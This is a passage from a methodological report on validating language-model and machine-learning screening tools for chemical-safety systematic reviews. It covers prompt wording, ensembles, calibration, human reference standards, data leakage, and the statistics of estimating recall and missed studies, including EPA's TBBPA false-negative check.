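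An abstract that doesn't mention a criterion would presumably score 4, or "neutral" on the scale, and the paper would be excluded. EPA's human screeners instead send unclear records to full-text screening. To do the same, a team would have to lower the cut-off to 4 or tell the model how to handle missing information. Many old toxicology reports have no abstract at all, and Hida and colleagues found that results got consistently worse when they removed abstracts.

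The criteria themselves can be ambiguous. For animal studies, the PFAS project's PECO statement accepts "Any exposure to PFAS (including mixtures containing PFAS)", but the next sentence accepts mixture studies "only if they include an arm with exposure to a PFAS alone". An abstract might report that rats that drank water containing four PFAS for 28 days developed heavier livers than unexposed rats. A model might score this abstract 6 and keep it if it gives more weight to the first sentence, or score it 3 if it gives more weight to the second, because the abstract mentions no group that received a single PFAS. Yet the full paper might describe such a group. The criterion needs an extra instruction, such as "if the abstract does not say whether any group received one PFAS alone, keep the record".

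Slightly changing a prompt's tone can also act like moving a threshold. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, wrote a neutral prompt and four others that leaned increasingly towards inclusion. As the prompts leaned further, the models kept more of the relevant records, but precision tended to fall. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, reorganised the criteria for a psychosis review and biased them towards inclusion. People had sent 659 of the 7,741 abstracts to full-text screening. Of those, the model Grok 4 Fast kept 99 with the original criteria and 408 with the new ones, but the number of other abstracts it kept rose from 91 to 1,548. Rewording a prompt after validation in effect creates a new tool, which the team should test again.

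Reviewers can add labelled examples to the prompt. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review*, grouped similar abstracts and, for each record the model screened, showed it one relevant and two irrelevant examples from the same group. This raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.458 to 0.552. Some teams instead use labelled records to refine the prompt's wording. The training sets in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* contained only five studies. Either way, the validator has to leave the labelled records used in the prompt or to refine it out of the test.

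Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on human decisions. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, using a small model and 315 abstracts, 38% of them relevant. On a test set of 56 abstracts with a similar mix, 89% of what the model kept was relevant. On the remaining 8,277 abstracts, of which only 34 were relevant, it kept 31 of the 34 along with more than 1,100 irrelevant ones, so its precision fell to under 3%. Recall was similar, at 94% on the test set and 91% on the remaining abstracts. The drop in precision came mostly from the lower prevalence, and a validator who saw only the small test would badly underestimate how much reading remained.

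Screening results also depend on how many records a team submits at once. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, screened 1,131 records for a psychology review about gaze. GPT-5.4 kept 83% of the eligible records when they uploaded files of about 100, but only 67% when they uploaded everything at once. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, found that the best number of records per prompt depends on the model. When a model returned no usable answer, Sanghera and colleagues kept the record, whereas Yamoah and colleagues' code discarded it by default. Discarding it is risky because a technical fault can then remove a relevant study without any sign of a mistake.

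### Combining several screeners

Two screeners, whether people or tools, can miss fewer studies than one if a record stays in whenever either of them keeps it. Suppose two tools each have a recall of 90% and a specificity of 92%, and their errors are unrelated. Together they miss 1% of relevant records instead of 10%. But they also keep about 15% of irrelevant records instead of 8%, because the probability that both discard an irrelevant record is only 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846.

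| Rule | Recall | Irrelevant records kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 90% | 78 | 19% |
| Keep if either of two says keep | 99% | 151 | 12% |
| Keep only if both say keep | 81% | 6 | 72% |
| Keep if at least two of three say keep | 97% | 18 | 52% |

The majority vote beats a single tool on both recall and precision here, but the calculation assumes that the tools' errors are unrelated. Tools can share errors, just as people do. Suppose that 5% of relevant records have abstracts so uninformative that every tool discards them, and that each tool still has an overall recall of 90%. Two tools together would find about 94.7% of the relevant records, and a hundred tools could not find more than 95%.

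The table below uses published counts to compare the number of relevant records that both screeners missed with the number expected if their errors were unrelated. For example, GPT-4o missed 26 of 271 relevant records and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 48, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be expected to miss about 5 of the same records (26 × 48 ÷ 271).

| Pair | Relevant records | Missed by each | Expected joint misses | Actual joint misses |
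|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Sanghera and colleagues) | 271 | 26 and 48 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice (Figalová and colleagues) | 316 | 55 and 54 | 9 | 40 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 (Figalová and colleagues) | 316 | 54 and 55 | 9 | 9 |
| Lead reviewer and student team (Figalová and colleagues) | 316 | 54 and 56 | 10 | 6 |

Running the same model twice helped least, and the two different models also missed far more of the same records than chance would produce. Pairing a person with a model worked much better. The gaze figures are too favourable, though, because the researchers confirmed eligibility only for records kept by at least one of four screeners: the lead reviewer, the student team, the first GPT-5.4 run and a Gemini model. The count therefore leaves out any eligible record that all four discarded.

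Models also share errors outside screening. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. These percentages don't transfer directly to screening, where each decision has only one wrong answer, but a majority vote still can't correct a mistake that most of the models make.

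Having one model check another does not always improve the results either. In Godhwani and Benrimoh's test, the second model saw the first model's decision before giving its own. In the psychosis review, Grok 4 Fast alone found 31 of the 71 studies that the human reviewers finally included. When GPT-5 nano checked its work and either model could keep a record, the pair still found 31, but false positives rose from 159 to 396. The pair found only 25 when the checker had a veto, and 22 when both models had to agree.

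Figalová and colleagues' results are more encouraging about using a model as the second reviewer alongside a person. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 together found 307 of the 316 eligible records, compared with 310 for the lead reviewer and the students, and each pairing left about 650 papers to read in full. The two opinions are independent only if the person decides before seeing the model's answer.

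Screening takes less human work if people review only the records on which models disagree or express doubt, as in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*. In the repeated GPT-5.4 runs, reviewers would have read 94 records, including 29 eligible ones that one run had missed. They would not have seen the 40 eligible records among the 583 that both runs discarded.

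A validator can't calculate the recall of a combination of screeners from the recall of each one, and so must test the whole combination on one set of records. The log should record each screener's separate answer, the rule for combining the answers, and whether any screener saw another's answer before giving its own.

### What a stated confidence is worth

Many tools attach a confidence to each decision. A tool is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90 of every 100 decisions made with 90% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups decisions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. If only 70 of those 100 decisions were correct, the gap for that group would be 0.2. The Brier score, also common, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a correct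 decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong decision and 0.01 for a correct one.

In Godhwani and Benrimoh's smaller review, the expected calibration error against people's full-text selections ranged from 0.05 for Claude Sonnet to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini. But Claude Sonnet, the best-calibrated model, kept only 60 of the 191 abstracts that people had selected. When relevant records are rare, a tool can be well calibrated and highly accurate yet miss most of them. For example, if 2% of records are relevant, a tool that discards every record with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has zero recall.

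The same problem affects the study's most favourable result. In the psychosis review, adding the checking model under the "either keeps" rule cut the Brier score from 0.45 to 0.05, but screening still found only 31 of the 71 included studies. A tool that discarded all 7,741 abstracts with 99% confidence would have scored even better, at about 0.01. Validators should therefore assess calibration separately for relevant studies and check how many of them the tool discarded with high confidence.

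Those confident mistakes matter most when confidence determines which records are checked again. Liu and colleagues passed a record to a stronger model only if the first model's confidence was below 0.9, so a relevant record that the first model discarded with 95% confidence never reached the second. This approach saved money because only 13% of records needed the second model, but average F1 rose only from 0.552 to 0.563. Liu and colleagues chose the 0.9 cut-off after comparing results at several values, so it could perform worse in a new review.

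### Different answers from the same tool

An LLM's answers vary between runs partly because of a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness the program allows when it picks each word. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it, because computers running calculations in parallel can finish them in a different order and round the results differently. Hida and colleagues ran 12 models five times each at temperature zero. GPT-4o's accuracy on one review had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not vary.

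Two runs of the same screening tool can find almost the same number of eligible records but differ in which ones they find. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same prompt and files. The runs found 261 and 262 of the 316 eligible records, but 14 of these appeared only in the first run and 15 only in the second. If a safety limit depended on one of those 29 papers, the outcome could depend on which run the team used.

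Sanghera and colleagues measured consistency with kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4o's median kappa across reviews was 0.94 with its best prompt, but its kappa fell to 0.79 in one review. Their human screeners had a median of 0.83. This comparison favors the model because it compares one model's agreement with itself with agreement between different people.

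Yamoah and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model made identical decisions at three temperature settings. They also reported that the model always took the most probable next word, and temperature has no effect in that mode. The test may therefore provide little evidence of how the model would behave with randomness switched on.

Updates are harder to control. Figalová and colleagues used web interfaces that showed a model's name but not its full version, and they could not rule out undocumented changes. In their tests with files of about 100 records, Gemini 3 Thinking found 77% of the eligible records and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 84%. If an update changed performance by that much but the displayed name stayed the same, the user's earlier validation would no longer apply, and the user might not notice.

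Using a dated version through a programming interface reduces this risk. Sanghera and colleagues, for example, recorded "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" rather than "GPT-4o". But providers eventually withdraw old versions, so a court or regulator may be unable to repeat the run years later. A model with downloadable weights is safer because the team can archive the weights and the software that runs them.

A team using any hosted model can rerun a fixed set of labelled records before each new batch. If the results change by more than the usual variation between runs, that would be a reason to stop and revalidate. The team should also save the model's raw answer for every record on the day of screening, since a later run may not reproduce it.

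## Building the set of human decisions used as the test

Measuring what a screening tool misses requires comparing its decisions with a reference standard, which is the set of decisions people made on the same records. Any mistake in the reference standard distorts the tool's measured recall, so anyone who doubts the recall figure will probably examine the human decisions first.

### Deciding what counts as relevant

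A validator could count as relevant every record that people kept on its abstract, only the papers they kept after reading the full text, or only the studies that the assessment used. This choice can greatly change the score. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) gives figures for two software-engineering reviews in which ChatGPT-4 discarded 51 of the 212 records that people had kept on the abstract, a recall of 76%. Only six of those 51 were still relevant after full-text screening, so the other 45 would not count as misses if the test used full-text decisions.

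For a safety decision, the best main measure is the share of studies included at full-text review that the tool keeps, because the concern is that it will exclude a study that meets the PECO statement. The final assessment uses too few studies for a meaningful percentage (five for 1,1,2-trichloroethane), so a validator should list them by name and say whether the tool kept each one.

I would keep full-text labels, even though a tool may lose marks over information missing from the title and abstract. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a test set built from software-engineering reviews, retains some criteria that nobody can judge from the title and abstract alone. But a relevant study that the tool excludes is lost whatever the reason, and a tool that can't tell whether a record qualifies should keep it.

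Many validators take their labels from published reviews, which is easy but imprecise. *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource* describes a collection of 544,157 titles and abstracts from 8,608 Cochrane reviews, which are widely respected reviews of medical evidence. According to the paper, the published lists of included and excluded studies only approximate the decisions the reviewers made while screening.

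### Drawing the sample and screening it blind

The test records should be a random sample of all the records the tool will screen. Researchers often remove awkward records first. Sanghera and colleagues dropped 8,604 of their 128,299 records because they had no abstract. In the gaze review, the lead reviewer removed 4,160 of 5,291 records by title before the comparison began, and Figalová and colleagues did not check those exclusions. A chemical validation that dropped records without abstracts would leave out many of the old laboratory reports that are hardest to screen.

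Random sampling requires a lot of screening when few records are relevant, since 1,000 records at a prevalence of 2% contain only about 20 relevant ones. A team can sample the likely relevant records more heavily, provided it records the sampling rates and weights the results accordingly. Adding favourite studies by hand is riskier, because people tend to remember well-known papers with clear abstracts.

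Borderline records can help the team clarify its criteria before the test. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, recommend studying the records on which several models disagree. For example, one model classified a study at Volvo Trucks as outside the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. Records picked this way are unusually difficult, so the team can't use them to estimate overall recall.

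Two people should then screen every sampled record without seeing each other's ratings, as *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* advises for any review. In a validation, they must also not see the tool's answers. A screener who knows that the tool kept a record may be more inclined to keep it, and the tool is then tested partly against its own answers. In one of the reviews that Mäntylä and colleagues analysed, a single researcher settled the final labels after checking conflicts with the models, so the agreement they report for that review is probably too high. Screeners should also avoid other language models. Figalová and colleagues told their student screeners not to use any.

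A third person settles disagreements, again without seeing the tool's answer. Bannach-Brown, Przybyła and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review*, used a platform that shows records in random order and doesn't tell reviewers whether they are the first, second or third to judge a record. The team should keep a list of the disputed records, because tools tend to make more errors on them too. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* reports a test in which human reviewers disagreed on 22 of 160 abstracts (14%), and those abstracts accounted for six of the tool's 29 errors (21%).

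This procedure still can't catch a relevant record that both people discard, because nobody checks its full text. This problem is known as partial verification bias. In the gaze review, 209 records went unverified for this reason, and another 63 because nobody could obtain the paper. A validator can reduce the problem by reading the full text of a random sample of the records that the tool and both people discarded.

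### How often people err

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, in *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, assigned 280 volunteers from 60 countries to screen 100 abstracts each, on either a drug topic or a public health topic. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract, and the researchers compared these with two published reviews. The journal version, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020), gives these results:

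| | Recall (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 86.6% (80.6–91.2%) | 79.2% |
| Two screeners | 97.5% (95.1–98.8%) | 68.7% |

One person therefore missed 13.4% of relevant studies and a pair missed 2.5%. If the two people's errors had been unrelated, a pair would have missed 1.8% (0.134 × 0.134), so their errors overlapped somewhat. Pairs also wrongly kept 31% of the irrelevant records, compared with 21% for one person. The participants were volunteers who had completed a training exercise, and a team of toxicologists might do better or worse.

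Individual screeners vary widely in how many relevant studies they miss. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, collected 23 cases from four earlier evaluations in which one person's screening could be compared with a reference standard. The median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0% to 58%. The median was 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones. The worst result came from a review in agri-food public health, a field closer to chemical safety than drug trials are. A reviewer with a master's degree and more than two years' experience missed 11 of 19 studies. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suspect that vague review questions contributed, since the same reviewer missed only three of 18 studies in the review with the narrowest question.

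Other comparisons found lower recall for single screeners than the trial did. Sanghera and colleagues had three researchers rescreen 800 records from published Cochrane reviews, and they found between 72% and 78% of the studies the reviews had included. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, graduate-level screeners found 81.7%. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites three older studies in which recall ranged from 47% to 90%, although pairs missed at most about 1%. Some of these shortfalls may be due to errors in the published reviews. The automated system in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* found 114 eligible studies across 12 Cochrane reviews, which had originally included 64, and two people checked the discrepancies. The project also updated the reviews, so some of the extra studies may have been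 published after the original searches.

Validators should be careful with another widely quoted figure, a human error rate of 10.76%. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) reported it in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, after examining 25 medical reviews covering 139,467 records. They describe 329,332 abstract-screening decisions, but their table shows that 50,398 of these came from full-text screening, which leaves 278,934. They counted a decision as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies, so a reviewer who kept an unclear abstract made an error if the study was later excluded at full text.

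Most of the errors must have been of that harmless kind. About 5.5% of the records ended up in the reviews, and at least one of the two screeners had kept each of those. Wrong exclusions can therefore be at most half of that, or about 2.7% of decisions. The remaining eight percentage points of error are records that someone kept and the review later dropped. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool with an error rate similar to people's may be adequate, but by their measure a tool that discarded every record would have an error rate of 5.5%, about half the human rate.

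### How wrong labels distort a tool's score

Errors in the reference standard can make a tool look worse or better than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are truly relevant and the tool keeps 18 of them, so its true recall is 90%.

| What the people got wrong | Records labelled relevant | Of those, kept by the tool | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Discarded 4 relevant records that the tool kept | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
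| Discarded 4 relevant records, including the 2 that the tool missed | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Kept 5 irrelevant records that the tool discarded | 25 | 18 | 72% |

The inflated score of 100% is the most worrying for a regulator, and it is quite likely to occur. A vague abstract can lead both the people and the tool to exclude a relevant record, and the calculation then doesn't count the miss. The drop to 72% shows that recall is very sensitive to wrong inclusions when relevant records are rare. The people wrongly included only five of 980 irrelevant records, about 0.5%, but the tool's measured recall fell by 18 percentage points.

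Labels would be far worse if they came from two reviewers who keep a record whenever either wants it. At the specificity in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, the two would wrongly keep about 307 of the 980 irrelevant records, so a perfect tool that kept only the 20 relevant ones would have a measured recall of about 6%. The rule works well for screening because full-text reading later removes the extra records, but a test needs labels assigned after that reading.

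### Using a model to find human mistakes

Bannach-Brown and colleagues used a model to look for errors in human screening decisions. Their search for animal studies of depression returned 70,365 records. Two people screened a random 5,749 of these as training data, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers divided the 5,749 into five parts, trained a model on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until every record had a score from a model that had not been trained on it. An experienced reviewer then rechecked the records where the score and the human decision differed most, and stopped after finding five human decisions in a row correct.

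The reviewer rechecked 75 records and found that people had wrongly excluded 36 and wrongly included 11. These 47 errors make up only 0.8% of the training records, but correcting them raises the number of relevant records from 760 to 785 (the paper gives 795 because of an arithmetic error). Double screening had therefore missed at least 4.6% of the relevant studies, and probably more, because the reviewer stopped early.

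They also rechecked a separate set of 1,251 records used to score the model and found eight relevant records that people had excluded. Correcting those eight labels raised the unchanged model's precision from 50% to 52.6%. Retraining the model on the corrected training data raised precision further, to 55.9%.

Rechecking only the records where the tool and the people disagree is an easy way to correct labels, but it favours the tool under test. Each correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, while mistakes that the tool and the people share go unnoticed. A fairer check would use a different model to pick the records that may be mislabelled, and add a random sample of records on which everyone agreed. The reviewer should also not know which answer came from the tool.

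Language models can find human errors too. In one of Mäntylä and colleagues' reviews, both screeners missed a paper on time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and both models flagged it. Affengruber, Kleijnen and Gartlehner (2026), in *Detecting false exclusions in single-reviewer literature screening*, plan to test four commonly used tools for catching such errors, but have so far published only the protocol.

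### Keeping tuning and test records apart

Teams usually try several prompts, models or cut-offs and pick the one that does best on some labelled records. Part of its success on those records is luck, so the team needs to test it on different records. The team should divide the labelled records at random before tuning starts, keep duplicate reports of one study in the same set, and not use the test records until the whole procedure is fixed. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the test results, it needs new test records.

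Published studies often break this rule. Sanghera and colleagues chose their prompts on a development set of 800 records, then tested them on 119,695. The development set contained 23 irrelevant records from each of 23 reviews, or 529 in total, which leaves 271 relevant records, the same number as in the full set. The final test therefore added tens of thousands of new irrelevant records but apparently no new relevant ones, so it tested precision well but recall poorly. Bannach-Brown and colleagues reported a recall of 98.7%, but they chose their cut-off on the same 1,251 records they used to measure recall. They acknowledge that this shows the best result the method could achieve.

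Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, provide a rare look at how much performance can drop when a tuned screening system is run on new records. They wanted to label 42,981 records for a review of automated reviewing. From many combinations of open models, they picked one that had found every relevant record in a labelled set of 1,800, and ran it on the 40,981 unlabelled records. People checked everything it kept and confirmed 1,767 relevant records. Zabaleta and Lin then read a random 500 of the 36,816 records it had discarded and found two relevant ones.

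Zabaleta and Lin describe two missed studies in a sample of 500 discarded records, a rate of 0.4%, as low. Across all the discarded records, that rate would mean about 147 missed studies and a recall of roughly 92%, compared with 100% on the tuning set. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two misses. Zabaleta and Lin also report 99.6% agreement when 250 records were relabelled 8 to 12 weeks later. This is reassuring about consistency, but someone who misunderstands a criterion can make the same mistake both times.

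### Leakage from published reviews

A language model's training text may include published reviews and their lists of included studies. A model tested on an old review might then select a study because its title was on the list, instead of applying the criteria. Researchers call this leakage or contamination. A model with web access could also find the review online, so the team should switch off search during the test.

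Few studies guard against contamination, in which a model has already seen the test data in training. Of the 29 papers on language-model screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined, nine tested models on new reviews, and only one of those that reused old reviews chose data published after the model's release. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports that only 58 of 177 software engineering papers mentioned contamination as a threat. Even a clean test set can become contaminated once it is public. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) warns that models released after October 2025 may have trained on SESR-Eval, which came out that month, and that its underlying reviews had already been public for years.

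Nobody seems to know how much leakage inflates screening scores. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) checked for it in a related task, extracting facts from news articles. Of 60 articles, 27 were newer than the models' training data, and accuracy on those was no worse than on the older ones. This is only weak evidence about screening, because news articles don't come with a published list of right answers for a model to memorise.

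The safest remedy is to use a review whose decisions are unpublished, ideally one still in progress. Another is to use records newer than the model's training data, but this suits chemical assessment less well because key studies are often decades old. A test built only from new papers would contain few of the poor abstracts found in older reports.

When the test uses old literature, keeping the screening decisions secret matters more than keeping the papers secret. A model trained on text about a 1985 mouse study will still have that advantage when the agency uses it for real screening. But its training can't have included published decisions for a chemical that nobody has reviewed. A regulator could have people screen old records on such a chemical and withhold their decisions until the test is over. Confidential company reports would also work if the agency can run the model on its own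 computers.

### Why one chemical may say little about the next

Results from even a clean, well-labelled test apply mainly to the records it came from. Madeyski and colleagues looked at results for 18 models on three medical reviews and found that no model did well on all three. They also report that accuracy in SESR-Eval ranged from 34% to 85% across its reviews, all from a single discipline.

The criteria can matter as much as the topic. Mäntylä and colleagues ran the same two models on several reviews and kept a paper if either model selected it. On five reviews, agreement with people was moderate to good, with kappa between 0.52 and 0.75. The sixth task was to find studies conducted in the software industry among 445 papers. One model accepted almost any mention of industrial relevance, so the pair would have kept 228 papers where the researcher kept 33, and kappa would have been 0.13.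 Mäntylä and colleagues changed the models and the rule for that task. A chemical criterion such as "occupational exposure" could easily cause a similar problem, since many abstracts mention workers only to explain why a chemical is important.

The kinds of studies available also differ between chemicals, so a tool tuned on one chemical may miss much of the literature on another. EPA's exposure classifier has this risk because most of its positive seeds came from one group of flame retardants. Precision also changes with prevalence. Bannach-Brown and colleagues calculate that their tool's precision would fall from 56% to about 30% if 5% of records were relevant instead of about 13%.

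An agency that wants to use one tool on many chemicals can test for this directly by tuning the tool on several chemicals, testing it on one left out of the tuning, and repeating the process until each chemical has been left out once. It should again report results separately for human, animal and exposure studies. If recall were 97% on four chemicals and 80% on a fifth, the next chemical could resemble the fifth, so the agency should label a fresh random sample of the next chemical's records before relying on the tool.

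## Calculating how many relevant studies were missed

Once people have labelled a set of test records, each record falls into one of four groups: relevant records the tool kept (true positives, TP), irrelevant records it kept (false positives, FP), relevant records it discarded (false negatives, FN) and irrelevant records it discarded (true negatives, TN). All the usual measures are calculated from these four counts. The table shows the main ones for the earlier example of 1,000 records, in which the tool kept 82 irrelevant records and 18 of the 20 relevant ones.

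| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| Miss rate | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
| False omission rate (elusion) | FN ÷ (FN + TN) | 2 ÷ 900 = 0.2% |
| Work saved over sampling (WSS) | (FN + TN) ÷ all records − miss rate | 90% − 10% = 80% |

The miss rate and the false omission rate count the same two missed studies but divide them by different totals. A simple formula connects them:

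false omission rate = miss rate × prevalence ÷ share of records discarded

When prevalence is low, the false omission rate is low almost regardless of how well the tool works. In the example it could never exceed 2.2%, because a tool that discarded 900 records and missed all 20 relevant ones would score 20 ÷ 900. If 1% of the 900 discarded records were relevant, the tool would have missed nine studies. Its recall would be 55% if the search contained 20 relevant studies, but 91% if it contained 100. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) give a similar warning in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. If 1% of a collection is relevant, the tool could have missed half of the relevant items even when a check shows that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection.

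WSS compares the tool with reading records in random order. Finding 90% of the relevant records that way would take about 900 records, and the tool needed 100, so it saved about 800 records, or 80% of the full set. But WSS gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of reading saved. In this example, each missed study lowers the score by five points, the same as reading 50 extra abstracts. A more cautious tool that kept 400 records and missed one study would score 55%, compared with 80% for the tool that missed two. Comparing tools at the same recall, such as 95%, avoids this problem.

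### What EPA's 5% could mean

For its evaluation of the flame retardant TBBPA, EPA used SWIFT-Review's keyword filters to choose which records its screeners would see. Commenters complained that the agency had given too little detail about how it validated this step. In response, EPA staff read records that the filters had set aside in three disciplines (physical and chemical properties, environmental fate, and hazard) and flagged a record as a false negative if it met the discipline's screening criteria. In the TBBPA protocol, EPA reports that "less than 5% of references were false negatives across all three disciplines", and adds that it repeated the check for several other chemicals.

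EPA does not say which references the 5% is a share of, or give counts from which a reader could work this out. The number of missed studies depends heavily on which references are meant. The table below illustrates this with the search that EPA ran in 2025 to update its TBBPA literature. That search returned 1,009 records, of which 570 went to the hazard screeners and 439 did not. After full-text screening, 67 of the 570 met the criteria. These search counts are real, but the numbers of missed studies in the table are hypothetical, and "less than 5%" could mean far less than 5%.

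| If the 5% is a share of | Hazard studies missed | Recall, with 67 found |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant studies | 3 or 4 | 95% |
| The 439 records set aside | 22 | 75% |
| All 1,009 records | 50 | 57% |

The middle row fits EPA's description best, because staff were reading the records set aside and flagging the relevant ones. But the 75% recall may be too low, because EPA does not say whether a flagged record had to pass full-text screening or only look relevant on its abstract. In the update, 67 of the 125 records that went on to full-text screening passed. If the 22 missed records passed at the same rate, about 12 would be relevant studies, and recall would be 85%.

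On that middle reading, the test is also very easy to pass in a discipline with few relevant records. In the same update, EPA sent 131 records to the environmental fate screeners and found eight that met the criteria. If 5% of the other 878 were relevant, the filter would have missed 44 studies and found eight, a recall of 15%. This is not an estimate of the filter's performance, since EPA had narrowed the fate search with extra terms. A filter that picked records at random would usually pass whenever fewer than 5% of all the records are relevant.

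A tool can do better than chance and have a low false omission rate, yet still miss most of the relevant papers. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a software-engineering review from SESR-Eval in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet discarded 326 of 515 relevant papers, or 63%. The false omission rate was only 3.5%, because the model discarded 9,293 papers in total.

EPA also does not say which version of its filter for human studies it validated. It revised the filter before the update to make it more sensitive. The old filter would have set aside 13 of the 570 hazard records, and EPA does not say how many of those 13 were relevant. EPA also narrowed the human health criteria for the update to neurotoxicity, thyroid effects and cancer, and it is unclear whether staff used the narrow or the wider criteria when they looked for false negatives.

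Earlier accounts of EPA's search terms were no more precise. In a poster on the National Academies website, EPA acknowledges that its discipline-specific searches for the first ten chemicals missed some relevant literature, so it ran a second round. EPA also says a shorter search string "found most key references", but gives no count in either case.

EPA could easily settle the question by publishing, for each chemical and discipline, how many records the filter passed, how many it set aside, and how many in each group were relevant after full-text screening. Staff appear to have read all the records set aside for the chemicals they checked. If so, there is no sampling error to calculate.

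Even then, the figure would cover only the filter. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), an article about document searches for lawsuits, defines recall for the overall effort, whatever mix of tools it uses. If a filter passes 75% of the relevant studies and screeners working down a ranked list find 95% of those, the whole process finds 71% of the relevant studies. If the filter passes 95%, the process finds 90%.

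### How many relevant records a test needs

If people cannot label the whole collection, they can label a random sample and count how many of its relevant records the tool kept. A tool with 95% recall has a 95% chance of keeping any one relevant record, so if the sample contains 59 relevant records, the tool's chance of keeping them all is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With lower recall, the chance is smaller still. If a tool does keep all 59, the validator can therefore say with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%. More generally, when a tool keeps all *n* relevant records in the sample, the lower limit on its recall at the same confidence level is 0.05^(1/*n*).

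A test that allows some misses needs more relevant records. The table shows how many it needs to demonstrate a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Relevant records needed | Records to screen at 2% prevalence | Chance that a tool with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 87% |

The last column is a reason to plan for more than the smallest test. An excellent tool would fail that test almost half the time by missing at least one of the 59 records. A tool with a true recall of 97%, which also meets the 95% target, would fail more than four times in five. The validator has to choose the number of allowed misses in advance, because adding records after a failure until the tool passes would make the stated confidence too high.

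The screening totals are also averages, so a random sample of 2,950 records has roughly an even chance of containing fewer than 59 relevant ones. To be 95% sure of finding at least 59, a team would have to screen about 3,600 records.

Many chemicals have too few relevant records for a precise estimate of recall. If a tool found all five relevant studies on a chemical, the lower limit on its recall would be only 55%. That limit describes how the tool might do on similar records elsewhere. If people have labelled every record for the chemical itself, the tool's recall on those records is 100%, with no margin of error. Madeyski and colleagues make the same distinction, and object to confidence intervals on results from a fully labelled review unless the researchers say which wider population the intervals describe.

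Validators should also be wary of a "margin of error of ±5% at 95% confidence". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* points out that this usually just means a random sample of 385 documents. The margin applies to percentages of the whole sample, such as prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the sample would contain about eight relevant records. If the tool kept all eight, its recall could still be as low as 69%.

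### Sampling the discard pile

If people will read every record the tool keeps, they can save effort by sampling only the records it discarded. They do need that sample, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels on the kept records alone can never set an upper limit on the number of relevant studies missed. Their proof compares two collections with identical kept records, one in which none of the discarded records is relevant and one in which all of them are. Any calculation based only on the kept records gives the same answer for both, so it can't rule out the worse case.

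If people read *n* randomly chosen discarded records and find none relevant, the upper 95% confidence limit on the false omission rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The limit is 5% for a sample of 59 records and 1% for a sample of 299.

Suppose a tool discards 4,000 records, and people have found 200 relevant studies among the records it kept. They check 300 of the discarded records and find no relevant studies. By the formula, up to 1% of the discarded records could still be relevant, or about 40 studies, so recall could be as low as 200 ÷ 240, or 83%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can give a misleading impression of perfect recall, as this one does.

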